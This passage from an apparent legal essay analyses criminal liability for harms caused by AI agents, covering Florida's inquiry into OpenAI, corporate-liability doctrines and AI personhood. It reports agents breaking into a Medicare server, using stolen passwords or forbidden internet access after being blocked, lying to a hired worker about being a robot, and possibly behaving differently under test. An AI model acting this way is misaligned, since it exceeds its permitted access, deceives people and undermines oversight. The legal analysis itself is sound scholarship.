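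The investigators seem to be trying to find out what people at OpenAI knew. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists what they demanded: policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes, organisation charts for three dates, and the names and roles of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The material could show whether anyone was supposed to review conversations like Ikner's. The announcement did not allege that an employee had read his questions before the shooting, though the case would be very different if one had.

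By mid-October 2026 Florida had not announced any charge against OpenAI. It had widened the inquiry to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, in which the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The state is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. In September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request is part of the civil case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*), so it does not depend on proof of a crime.

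### Florida's proposed offence

In September 2026 Uthmeier also proposed a law to punish companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. "A chatbot cannot be charged," he said, but the corporation that designed and trained it can, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The law would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that participates in a crime, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state. Legislators cannot consider the proposal before March unless someone calls a special session.

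Uthmeier's office did not publish a full text or say what a company would have to know or intend, and the offence's effect depends almost entirely on that requirement. If the offence required no fault, a company could be guilty because its chatbot told a burglar when a shop closed, and so could a business that merely resold the chatbot. If it required an intention to help the criminal, it would bring heavier penalties but cover few companies that existing law does not already cover.

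### Abetment of suicide in India

Uthmeier has also cited chatbots that encouraged users to kill themselves. India has an offence that closely fits this conduct when a person does it. Under section 108 of the BNS, anyone who abets a suicide faces up to ten years in prison. Section 107 allows a life sentence or the death penalty if the victim was a child or a person of unsound mind.

Suicide is not a crime in India, so someone can be guilty of abetting it even though nobody else has committed an offence. The abettor must still be a person, and Indian courts also require intention. In *Ramesh Kumar v State of Chhattisgarh* (2001), a husband told his wife during a quarrel that she was free to do as she wished and go where she liked, and she set herself on fire. The Supreme Court acquitted him of abetting her suicide because words spoken in anger are not instigation if the speaker does not intend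 the consequences. In *S.S. Chheena v Vijay Kumar Mahajan* (2010), the court required a clear guilty intention and an active or direct act that drove the person to suicide.

Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely 20-year-old man, night after night, that his family would be better off without him, and he kills himself. A human friend who sent the same messages, intending him to act on them, would be guilty under section 108, but the chatbot would not. Its developer wanted to keep users talking, not to drive them to suicide. If the developer's staff knew the model sent such messages to suicidal people and left it running, that would be reckless, and many people would think it deserved punishment, but section 108 requires an intention to instigate or aid the suicide.

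An Indian prosecutor could instead charge the responsible staff with causing death by negligence. The courts require the negligence to be the direct cause of death, and the defence would argue that the man's own decision caused his death. That argument is weaker if the user was a child or seriously ill, because that user's decision is not free and informed in the sense *Kennedy* requires.

Under England's Suicide Act 1961, a person can be guilty of encouraging suicide without knowing or identifying who might be encouraged. A developer of mass-market software therefore could not defend itself by saying that it did not know the victim. But the encouragement must still be intentional.

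### AI agents that hire people

A chatbot can only supply words, but an AI agent with access to a credit card can also hire someone. In a paper published in April 2026, Krook imagines agents using online labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork to hire people for the physical parts of a crime. The platform RentAHuman exists for agents to hire people. One job listed there in February was to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David at the door of a club in Barcelona. Some users call the platform a scam, so its existence shows only that it is possible for agents to hire people this way.

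Krook's introduction describes three scenarios. In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company, arrange its finances and run its meetings. In the second, a user hides behind false identities, and nobody can tell what the user asked for. In the third, a user has a team of agents carry out a crime, and the agents hire workers who each see only a small part of it. The table shows the likely results under ordinary rules, and some of these results differ from Krook's.

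| Scenario | User | Worker | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns a lawful request into a crime | Not guilty, unless the user finds out and carries on | Guilty if the worker knowingly commits an offence | Not guilty of fraud, which requires dishonesty |
| The user is unknown | Guilty if he or she wanted the crime, but police may never find or convict anyone | Depends on knowledge, and perhaps on proof that the user was guilty | Probably not guilty, because nobody can show what the agent was told to do |
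| A team of agents divides up a crime the user wants | Guilty, however long the chain of agents | Guilty if the worker knew enough about the crime | Probably not guilty, because the user chose to commit it |

The body of the paper adds two scenarios, one with a user who deliberately gets round an agent's safeguards and one with a group of users. Across all five scenarios, Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each party in each scenario. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, may be liable in ten and is not liable in nine. Counting each party separately exaggerates the responsibility gap, because a crime falls into the gap only if nobody is guilty of it. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent itself, which matters little if a person, such as a bank robber, is convicted.

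A long chain of agents does not protect a guilty user either, because a user who wanted the robbery wanted it however many agents arranged it. Krook suggests instead that when agents create further agents, the user's instructions become too remote to establish intent. A long chain does make proof harder, mostly because there are more records to recover and some may be missing.

### What the workers knew

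In one of Krook's examples, a user wants to carry out a terrorist attack. The AI agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage space, and others to find out where a sporting event will be held and buy tickets. Each task is lawful, and a worker who knows about only one of them has no reason to suspect an attack. The user is guilty, and the workers are innocent agents.

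A worker can be guilty without knowing the whole plan. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that others used to break into a bank in London. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that it was enough for him to know that they intended a crime of that type, even if he did not know which bank or what date. Merely suspecting that they planned something illegal would not have been enough.

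A worker who avoids asking questions may still be guilty through wilful blindness. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Mexico offered a man $100 to drive a car across the border. The driver knew the car had a secret compartment but said he did not know what was in it. It held 110 pounds of marijuana. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction because he had deliberately avoided finding out. Many jobs that an agent might post would resemble this one, with a stranger offering good money for an easy task and no explanation. After *Global-Tech*, though, finding the job a little odd would not be enough to make the worker guilty.

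Suppose the site in the price-collection case blocks the agent, which then offers a worker $15 to log in with the password it has found and download the customer list. The agent tells him that its client has permission. If he believes this, he is not guilty, and neither is the firm's owner, who asked only for prices. If the job also requires him to hide his location and delete the messages afterwards, and he decides not to ask why, a jury could well find that he knew the client had no permission. He would then be guilty of the break-in as a principal, because he did it himself.

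A worker who knowingly helped while the agent did the break-in would be harder to convict. Krook makes the worker's guilt depend on knowledge, but knowledge is not always enough. If a worker rents a server for an agent, knowing the agent will use it to hack a company, and the agent's user asked for nothing illegal, then nobody has committed the hacking offence that the worker helped with. Prosecutors could still try charging the worker under the Serious Crime Act in England or section 46 of the BNS in India.

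If an unknown user's agent may have committed the crime without instructions, a worker who helped it could argue that there is reasonable doubt about whether anyone was guilty as a principal. The agent's messages to the worker might be the only evidence of what the user wanted. Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to blame the worker because he is the only person they can identify, much as prosecutors charged the safety driver in the Uber case.

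Two of Krook's statements of English law are out of date. The paper says someone who only assisted escapes liability if the user gives up the robbery. Since the Serious Crime Act 2007, a worker who rents out a van believing it will be used in a robbery can be guilty even if the robbery never takes place. Krook also treats a user as liable for a more serious crime that the user only foresaw as possible, relying on the 1984 ruling that *Jogee* overturned.

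### Crimes that are hard to divide

One objection to these scenarios is that few crimes can be divided so that no worker understands what he is doing. Once the fertiliser, backpack and tickets have been obtained, someone still has to build the bomb and carry it in, just as someone has to point a gun at the bank's cashier. Whoever does these things nearly always knows that they are crimes. In Krook's bank robbery scenario, the agent's workers rent and drive a van and teach the user to shoot and pick locks, but the user robs the bank. Each additional worker is also a possible witness who may become suspicious and call the police, and paying him more to overcome his doubts gives him another reason to be suspicious.

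The objection holds for most robberies and burglaries, but deception can make even the final act look harmless. In February 2017 two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and killed him. Both said men had hired them for what they thought was a television prank. In 2019 Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and let the other plead guilty to a lesser offence. That plot needed human organisers who met the women in person, so it would be harder for an AI agent to arrange through a labour platform.

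Online crimes are much easier to divide, because the agent can do the incriminating part itself and hire people only for what software cannot do. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a 2023 test in which the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model told the worker it had poor eyesight. In a real fraud, a hired worker might open a bank account or forward a parcel without seeing the message that deceived the victim.

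## When the accused is a company

The developer in the price-collection case is a company, which has no mind, yet a jury may have to ask what it knew. Courts and legislatures therefore treat the thoughts of certain people, or certain features of the organisation, as the company's state of mind. Most of their methods attribute a human's guilty mind to the company, so they fail when no human had one. Australia has a method that might still work in that situation, and the Medicare breach would be a hard test of it.

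### An employee's crime in the United States

American judges took the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") from the law of agency, and the Supreme Court accepted it for criminal cases in 1909. A company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior or disobeyed instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), managers of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, had twice told their purchasing agent not to take part in a boycott of certain suppliers. He threatened one of the suppliers anyway, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction.

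The rule also works when employees build software to commit a crime. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis gives the example of poster sellers on Amazon who agreed to fix prices. One seller's program set its price just below the lowest outside competitor's, and the other seller's program matched that price. The programs carried out nearly all of the scheme, but people had designed them to collude, so prosecutors had someone to charge.

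If no employee did wrong, there is nothing to attribute to the company. Diamantis explains why this will happen often with AI. The programmers may work for a different company from the one using the software. The harm may come from an unexpected combination of one company's program, a second company's use of it and a third company's hardware. Even within one company, large teams build these systems, and one programmer's work may not be enough to explain what went wrong.

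The disputed doctrine of collective knowledge fills part of this gap. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved a jury instruction that if different employees each knew one part of what the bank had to report, the bank knew all of it. According to Diamantis, few courts elsewhere have adopted the doctrine.

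The collective knowledge doctrine would suit the Hugging Face case, where different staff at OpenAI saw different warnings. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and combining their knowledge doesn't produce an intention that none of them had. The doctrine would be more useful for an offence based on recklessness, though even then each piece of information counts only if someone read it.

### Senior people in England and India

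English courts traditionally look for a company's "directing mind and will", which usually means the directors and perhaps a few top managers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket chain escaped conviction for a misleading price because the branch manager at fault was too junior to count as the company. This identification rule favours large companies, because a small firm's owner is plainly its directing mind, while a big developer may leave important safety decisions to people who are not part of its directing mind.

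The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule. A company is now guilty if a senior manager, acting within actual or apparent authority, commits one of the economic crimes listed in the Act, which include fraud, bribery and money laundering but not hacking. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, which could well include a developer's head of research. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending the rule to every offence. That would make it easier to convict a company whose head of research knowingly let an intrusion continue. A senior manager would still have to commit the offence, so the clause would make no difference to a company whose senior managers were all innocent.

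Companies in India used to argue that they could not be tried for an offence with a compulsory prison sentence, because a company cannot be imprisoned. In the leading case, *Standard Chartered Bank v Directorate of Enforcement* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by three votes to two and held that a court can impose the fine alone. Five years later, in a case involving Motorola, it confirmed that a company can have criminal intent, which courts attribute to it from the people who control it. India's position is therefore close to the English one. Section 85 of the Information Technology Act also makes the people in charge of a company's business guilty of its hacking offences, unless they prove that they did not know of the offence or took all due care to prevent it. The section applies only if the company itself has committed an offence.

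### Corporate culture in Australia

Part 2.5 of the Australian *Criminal Code* has separate rules for a company's conduct and its fault. The conduct of any employee, agent or officer acting within the scope of their job is treated as the company's. ("Agent" almost certainly has its agency-law meaning here, which excludes AI agents.) Intention, knowledge or recklessness is attributed to the company if it authorised or permitted the offence, expressly or by implication.

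A prosecutor can prove this through the board of directors, or through a "high managerial agent", someone senior enough for their conduct to represent the company's policy. In the second case, the company has a defence if it exercised due diligence. The prosecutor can instead prove that a corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach of the law, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture requiring compliance. The code defines culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", so written rules that everyone ignores are a weak defence. The culture only has to exist in the part of the company where the events took place.

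The code has a separate rule for negligence, which lets a court consider the conduct of many employees together. Evidence of negligence can include poor supervision or a poor system for passing on information. The scattered warnings at OpenAI fit that description fairly well, but Australia's federal hacking offences are not based on negligence, so the rule would not help a prosecutor prove them.

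### Applying the Australian rules to the Medicare breach

The obvious charge is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), cited this offence as a relevant example but would not say whether anyone had committed it.

Data is "restricted" only if an access control system protects it. Information Age reports that OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its model had made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The defence might argue that nothing controlled access. The prosecution would reply that the interface offered the public certain statistics and that the agent bypassed it to reach internal files. In the email, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had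 accessed credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts this. If the agent did access credentials, it would be harder to describe the data as open to everyone.

To prove OpenAI's conduct, a prosecutor would start with the employee who told the agent to research medical spending, because that employee's conduct would count as the company's. But an automated system may have assigned the task, since the review that found the breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In that case, the prosecutor would look for whoever set up the run and gave the agent internet access without the usual safeguards.

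The intention and knowledge that the offence requires are harder to prove. A company spokesperson told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", and no public evidence contradicts this. Where an offence requires intention, the code does not let a prosecutor prove instead that a director or senior manager was reckless.

The remaining option is culture, for which the prosecutor would need evidence that the people running these agents tolerated break-ins, or that the company had no working practice of preventing them. This might include earlier intrusions that staff saw and did not report, or scores that rewarded an agent for getting data by any route. Some of the public evidence points in this direction. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and in late May, three weeks before the breach, a team had seen another agent using forbidden internet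 access. The alert of 27 June is less useful because it came eight days after the breach. It could show how the company usually responded, but not what anyone had learned by 19 June.

Two academics quoted by Information Age are harsher. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", and that OpenAI could have prevented such hacks by disconnecting its computers from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University calls the word "misaligned" disingenuous because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". Walsh's point is good evidence of carelessness. McKay's would help a prosecutor who could show that staff knew what kinds of obstacle the models were overcoming, but training a model to be persistent does not in itself amount to tolerating crime.

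It is also legally unclear whether a company's culture can supply an intention that no human had. The code refers to a company permitting "the commission of the offence" and to the employee who committed it, which suggests that a person must first commit a crime that the company then tolerates. The code can also be read as requiring only the conduct from an employee, with the company's culture supplying the fault. This second reading better fits the purpose of the provisions, since their drafters wanted to cover organisational faults. But Australian courts have rarely applied the provisions, and a judge would probably hesitate to find intentional hacking where the evidence shows poor supervision. Hattie expects proof of fault to be "very difficult", and on the public evidence he is right.

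A prosecution might also need the Attorney-General's written consent, because OpenAI is a foreign company and may have acted entirely abroad. In September the prime minister said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Services Australia would not say whether it would refer the matter to the police, and no referral has become public. The government has been more specific about its plans for new law, which include a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

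### Treating the AI as part of the company's mind

Diamantis (2020) argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that courts must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" what its servers store and "intends" what its automated systems decide. He would have courts do this instead of looking for a guilty employee. He borrows from the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include things outside the brain, such as a card index or a calculator, if they help enough with remembering or thinking. On this view, a company that relies on software to make its decisions would be thinking with the software.

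In his summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he turns this into a rule of equal treatment. If a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, a court should attribute to the company the state of mind it would attribute to one whose employees had behaved the same way. In the price-collection case, an employee who was blocked, found a stranger's password and used it would have known that the access was unauthorised, so the court would find that the firm knew it too.

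The company must also have acted. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes counting an algorithm's conduct as the company's if the company both controls the algorithm and claims a substantial share of its benefits. Diamantis calls such an algorithm "employed" and would make the company liable for it as for a human employee. Signs of control include designing, monitoring and modifying the algorithm, and being able to override it or shut it down. Uber meets the test for its self-driving car, but the owner of a Michigan car-parts plant where a robot killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook, in 2015 might not. The robot had entered an area where it should not have been. The plant benefited from the robot, but it apparently did not design it and may not have been able to modify or stop it.

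The best argument for all this concerns incentives. If a human price collector used the stranger's password to help the firm, an American court could convict the firm, even if its owner had forbidden it. The firm would probably escape conviction if an AI agent did the same. Oxford Law Blogs warns that this difference encourages companies to replace employees with algorithms before anyone has tested them properly.

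The proposal is less convincing about what a company knows. The records of the Medicare breach presumably sat on OpenAI's servers for weeks before its security team found them among billions of others. If storing a record counts as knowing what it says, OpenAI knew about the breach in June and knowingly stayed silent for weeks. A sensible version would count only information that the company could readily find and normally relied on. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal metrics for corporate knowledge that an auditor or court could check.

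Supporters also point out that the law attributes knowledge and intent to companies, which have no minds either. This argument, which appears in the NYU Journal of Law & Business, answers anyone who thinks guilt requires consciousness. But courts have so far based those attributions on what real people thought or, in Australia, on the company's actual practices. Attributing an intention that nobody had to a company is a much larger step.

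### Strict liability and acts against company policy

Critics can object that the proposal amounts to strict liability, since a company would be guilty whenever its AI did something that looked deliberate. Diamantis replies that his control-and-benefit test establishes only who acted, and that a prosecutor must still prove fault. He rejects strict liability because it could discourage useful innovation and because he thinks most crimes should require blame.

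The reply works only if the evidence of fault comes from something other than the AI's conduct. Suppose two developers' agents each meet 10,000 blocked sites. One developer has done nothing about a 3% rate of break-ins, and its agents cause about 300. The other has spent heavily to reduce the rate to 0.1%, and its agents cause about ten. If every login that looks deliberate counts as proof that the company intended it, both developers are guilty of intentional hacking, and the second developer's work reduces only the number of charges.

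Diamantis mentions two tests that would separate them. William Laufer's test is whether an average company of similar size and structure would have had the guilty state of mind in the same circumstances. Pamela Bucy's is whether the company's ethos encouraged the crime, which is similar to the test in the Australian code. With either test, the proposal would not impose strict liability, but it would also cover fewer cases, because many companies whose agents misbehave will be no worse than average.

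The other objection is that the AI broke the company's rules. Under *Hilton Hotels*, this would not help an American company whose employee did the same, so with equal treatment it would not help here. Diamantis accepts that the existing rule can be unfair to a company when a rogue employee deliberately evades its reasonable compliance programme, and in 2021 he called *respondeat superior* a very poor measure of fault. His later model of the employed algorithm nevertheless borrows the rules for employees. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria for any such model and finds that most available models fail to meet them.

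A company's written policy deserves some weight, but less when it governs software than when it governs staff. A developer can give a model the same opportunity to break a rule a thousand times before release and change how it responds, which an employer cannot do with someone it is about to hire. If the developer's tests show that the model breaks a rule in 3 of every 100 blocked tasks, the developer is selling a product that does not reliably do what the rule requires. A policy should count in the company's favour when the company tested whether the model followed it and acted on the results.

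*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests a more cautious use of the AI's behaviour. It would treat the AI's apparent goals, capacity for prediction and safety design as evidence about the people and companies behind it, without treating the AI's state as the company's. The safety design is the most useful of these, because somebody chose it. Apparent goals are weaker evidence of human intent, because training can give a model a goal its developer never wanted. Under this approach, the company is innocent if the humans were blameless. Diamantis considers this a gap, but it is what criminal law ordinarily requires.

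### What a sentence could achieve

A conviction might not cost a large developer much. Walsh calls OpenAI a trillion-dollar company, while the maximum fine for a company in the Medicare case would be A$198,000 per offence (600 penalty units at A$330) under Australia's general formula for converting prison terms into fines. In the United States, the usual maximum for a company convicted of a first, minor CFAA offence is $200,000, though a court can impose up to twice the gain or loss. In the earlier example, retraining the model costs $1 million. If each conviction cost $200,000, a developer interested only in money would retrain only if it expected more than five convictions.

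American courts can also put a company on probation, with conditions such as an outside monitor. After a gas explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, a federal court fined the utility Pacific Gas and Electric $3 million in 2017 and gave it five years' probation. Under the probation, the supervising judge demanded information about the company's power lines and ordered it to follow the rules on clearing trees. But probation didn't make the company safe. During that period its equipment started the Camp Fire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

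It might work better for an AI developer, because retraining a model can change the behaviour of every copy, which no manager can do with a workforce. A court could require independent tests before release, monitoring of every agent with internet access, preserved logs, and notice to victims within days. It could also set a maximum rate of forbidden logins. But a model that detects signs of a test could stay within that limit during testing and exceed it in use, so the monitor would need access to records of real use as well as test results.

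### The firm and the developer

In the price-collection case, the firm's small size helps the prosecution because, under almost any rule, the owner's state of mind counts as the firm's. But the owner wanted only prices. The developer's size makes prosecution harder because many employees each knew something, but none intended a break-in.

| Rule | The firm | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| US *respondeat superior* | Not guilty, unless an employee saw the login and told the agent to carry on | Not guilty, because no employee intended the access |
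| US collective knowledge | Adds nothing | Helps to prove knowledge of the risk, but not intention |
| English identification and senior manager rules | Not guilty, because the owner did not intend or know of the login | Not guilty, unless a sufficiently senior person committed the offence |
| Indian law | Not guilty, because nobody in control acted dishonestly | Not guilty, for the same reason |
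| Australian corporate culture | Not guilty on the evidence of one incident | Arguable, if managers treated such break-ins as an acceptable cost |
| Diamantis's proposal | At risk, if it had enough control over the agent | At risk, especially because the behaviour was a known pattern |

The Australian case against the developer would depend on what its managers did with the test result. If they recorded the 3% rate, told customers and began retraining, the company had a culture of compliance, though an imperfect one. If they decided that customers would rather have the prices, a prosecutor could argue that the company tolerated the break-ins, and its written rules against them would be a weak defence.

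Diamantis's proposal would be hardest on the firm. The firm could watch the agent, stop it and refuse to approve its steps, and it wanted the prices, so a court might find that it had enough control and benefit to treat the login as its own act. But only the developer could retrain the model, and only the developer had seen the 3% figure. Diamantis admits that several companies may share control of one algorithm and that sorting this out would be expensive. A small firm might plead guilty to avoid the expense.

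## Whether the AI itself can be an offender

Under the ordinary rules, the most likely outcome of the price-collection case is that no person or company is guilty of the break-in, even though the agent did everything a human intruder would have done. Some scholars conclude that criminal law should be able to convict the agent itself.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In Krook's summary of the argument, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can do both, so it is responsible for defects. A learning machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee, and its operator has no better control over it, so blaming either of them would be unfair. Matthias concludes that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible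 for some of the harm they cause.

The argument leaves no room for partial foresight. The developer in the price-collection case could not have predicted that its agent would use this password on this site, but it had measured how often its agents did similar things. Gervais and Nay therefore focus on the decision to deploy a system rather than the moment of harm. Somebody nearly always makes that decision, and a person can be reckless about a risk without foreseeing exactly how the harm will occur.

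In 50 trials meant to show what deployers ought to know, one obstacle after another blocked an agent's task. Some agents gave up, and some switched programming languages or wrote encryption code by hand to get round the obstacles, but none switched to a different objective. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. After results like these, a deployer can hardly claim to be surprised when a blocked agent persists.

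This reply narrows the gap without closing it, because some deployers take only justified risks, and most hacking offences require more than recklessness.

### The cases that remain

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) uses the term "Hard AI Crime" for a crime that a machine in effect commits when no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. Many apparent examples do not qualify. If a user tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account and the police never find the user, the user is still the offender and the crime is unsolved. If a developer recklessly releases an agent that breaks into computers, the developer is at fault. The law lacks an offence that covers this conduct, but a legislature could create one without deciding the status of AI.

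The most common genuine example will probably involve a careful developer. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which spent heavily to cut its rate of break-ins to 0.1%, also warns its customers about the remaining risk and monitors their agents. If one agent still breaks into a competitor's site, nobody has done anything wrong. One could call this an accident, as people do when a well-maintained brake fails, but that answer is uncomfortable because an agent, unlike a brake, can look for another way around when something stops it.

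Fault can also be spread too thinly to support a prosecution, as when hundreds of strangers each contribute a harmless piece of an open-source agent that later commits fraud. In other cases, there may be nobody left to charge. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Even a company might have no people in it. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A prosecutor could charge such a company, but the usual rules of corporate guilt depend on finding a guilty employee or director, and there might be none.

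### A guilty mind defined by function

Hallevy's third model makes the AI system itself liable in these cases. In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, he writes that once an AI entity meets every element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". The system's guilt would not excuse any human who was also guilty.

The model needs a fault element that software can satisfy. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, supply one by defining mental states by what they do. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of intention as a commitment to a plan. On their account, a system believes something if some fact causes it to enter an internal state, and that state helps make it behave as the fact requires. It has a goal if an internal state makes it tend towards a result and lapses once the system achieves that result.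 It has an intention when it has selected a plan to carry out, given its beliefs and goals. Their example is a program with 15 minutes to find the cheapest copy of a piece of music. When the time is up, it believes a certain seller is the cheapest and intends to buy from that seller.

By this test, the agent in the price-collection case believed that the site had blocked it, had the goal of getting the prices, and intended to log in. It would count as knowing that the access was unauthorised if some internal state tracked that fact and affected its behaviour, for instance by making it hide the login.

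By this test, even a thermostat has a goal, because it has an internal state that keeps the heating on until the room reaches 20 degrees and then lapses. Lagioia and Sartor exclude such devices by also requiring an offender to respond to reasons. It must be aware of what it is doing, recognise the rules that apply, and understand how a sanction would affect its interests, but it need not care about right and wrong. They compare such a system to a psychopath who obeys the law only to avoid punishment, and whom the law generally still holds responsible. Unlike a psychopath, who wants to stay out of prison for his own sake, an AI agent may have no interests that a court could threaten.

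Proof would also be a problem. Lagioia and Sartor had in mind systems that keep their beliefs, goals and plans in separate stores, which an expert could open and read, but a language model has no such stores. Lagioia and Sartor accept that the internal state of a neural network may be unreadable after the event, and that a system could lie about it. As a fallback, they suggest presuming that the system intended the likely consequences of what it knowingly did. That presumption is about how human minds work, and nobody has established that it holds for software.

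Their more persuasive point is that the difference between intended and accidental harm matters even if nobody punishes the machine. Suppose a hospital robot follows the normal treatment and the patient dies of an allergy the robot did not know about. The hospital needs to give the robot better information. But if the robot knew about the allergy and chose the drug to save the cost of expensive treatment, better information would not help, and its developer would have to change its goals.

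### The Random Darknet Shopper

Lagioia and Sartor apply these ideas to the bot mentioned earlier, which bought ecstasy for a Swiss art exhibition. Its creators gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on one random item from a dark web marketplace. Besides ten ecstasy pills, it bought fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a set of fire brigade master keys. The public prosecutor in St Gallen seized the bot and its purchases. Three months later he dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the artwork raised justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs.

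In most of the variations Lagioia and Sartor then consider, the artists wanted drugs or took an unreasonable risk, and the artists' guilt depends on the ordinary rules on innocent agents, recklessness and unplanned crimes. The bot would be the only possible offender if the artists had neither intended the purchase nor been reckless, and if the bot itself met the functional test. Even then, a court could not convict the bot, because it is not a legal person.

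In the real case, the artists sent the bot to a place where illegal goods were on sale, and it chose at random. Nothing suggests that it meant to buy ecstasy or had any belief about what ecstasy was. The case is a better example of people taking a risk than of a machine with a guilty mind.

### The case for punishing an AI

Hallevy's best argument is the comparison with companies, which courts convict even though they have no minds and cannot go to prison. Abbott and Sarch take the comparison seriously. Courts often convict a company by attributing an employee's state of mind to it, and in principle they could attribute a developer's state of mind to an AI. But in a Hard AI Crime, no developer has a guilty mind to attribute. Where a developer does have one, the court can convict the developer, so attributing it to the AI is mostly unnecessary.

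A legislature could instead create strict liability offences for AI systems. Abbott and Sarch think the usual objection to strict liability, that it condemns people who have done nothing wrong, has less force against something without feelings or interests. Strict liability offences still require a voluntary act, so the legislature would also have to redefine what counts as one. As an alternative, Abbott and Sarch sketch a new test of machine fault, in which experts would testify about whether the system could take legally protected interests into account and whether it gave them too little weight. They accept that the test is not yet workable.

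The law professor Ying Hu would hold a robot criminally liable only if it makes morally significant decisions, can communicate them, and acts without immediate supervision. In 2019 these conditions described future machines. Many AI agents now arguably meet them, so the conditions would exclude far fewer systems than they would have then.

Punishing an AI could have some benefits. Shutting it down would deprive its owners and developers of its profits, which would encourage them to be careful. A conviction would also be official recognition that the victim had been wronged. Another law professor, Christina Mulligan, defends punishing robots as revenge that gives their victims psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch reply that a punishment's popularity does not make it just.

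Abbott and Sarch also list drawbacks to punishing AI. Innocent owners and users would bear some of the losses. People might trust AI systems too much if courts treated them as responsible actors. An AI would need legal personhood to stand trial, and might then gradually acquire rights, as American companies have. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because modest new duties on people and wider civil liability would bring most of the same benefits with less upheaval. They are right. For example, if the aim is to deter careless development by taking away developers' profits, a court can do that more simply by fining the developer.

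### Personhood without rights

A legislature might try to avoid the problem of rights by giving AI systems only duties. Lagioia and Sartor describe this as a thin form of personhood, which requires only that some rule imposes a duty on the AI and a sanction for breaking it. In practice it would be hard to withhold rights entirely, because a fine has no effect on a system that cannot own money, and a fair trial requires that someone be allowed to speak for the accused.

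Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, offer the best practical argument for some kind of personhood. They set aside whether an AI is conscious and ask which obligations it would be useful to give it. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize the money of an AI agent that had outlived its owner, or "arrest" its software.

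This would be a sensible remedy for a real problem, but it does not require a criminal conviction. A court can arrest a ship without finding it guilty of a crime. American courts already hear civil forfeiture cases against property used in crime, and they could take an ownerless agent's money and servers in much the same way.

Legislatures have shown little enthusiasm for AI personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that rule out AI personhood; Idaho's provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". Such a statute would prevent a state judge from adopting Hallevy's third model, but prosecutors could still use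 an AI's conduct as evidence against a human.

### Deterrence without blame

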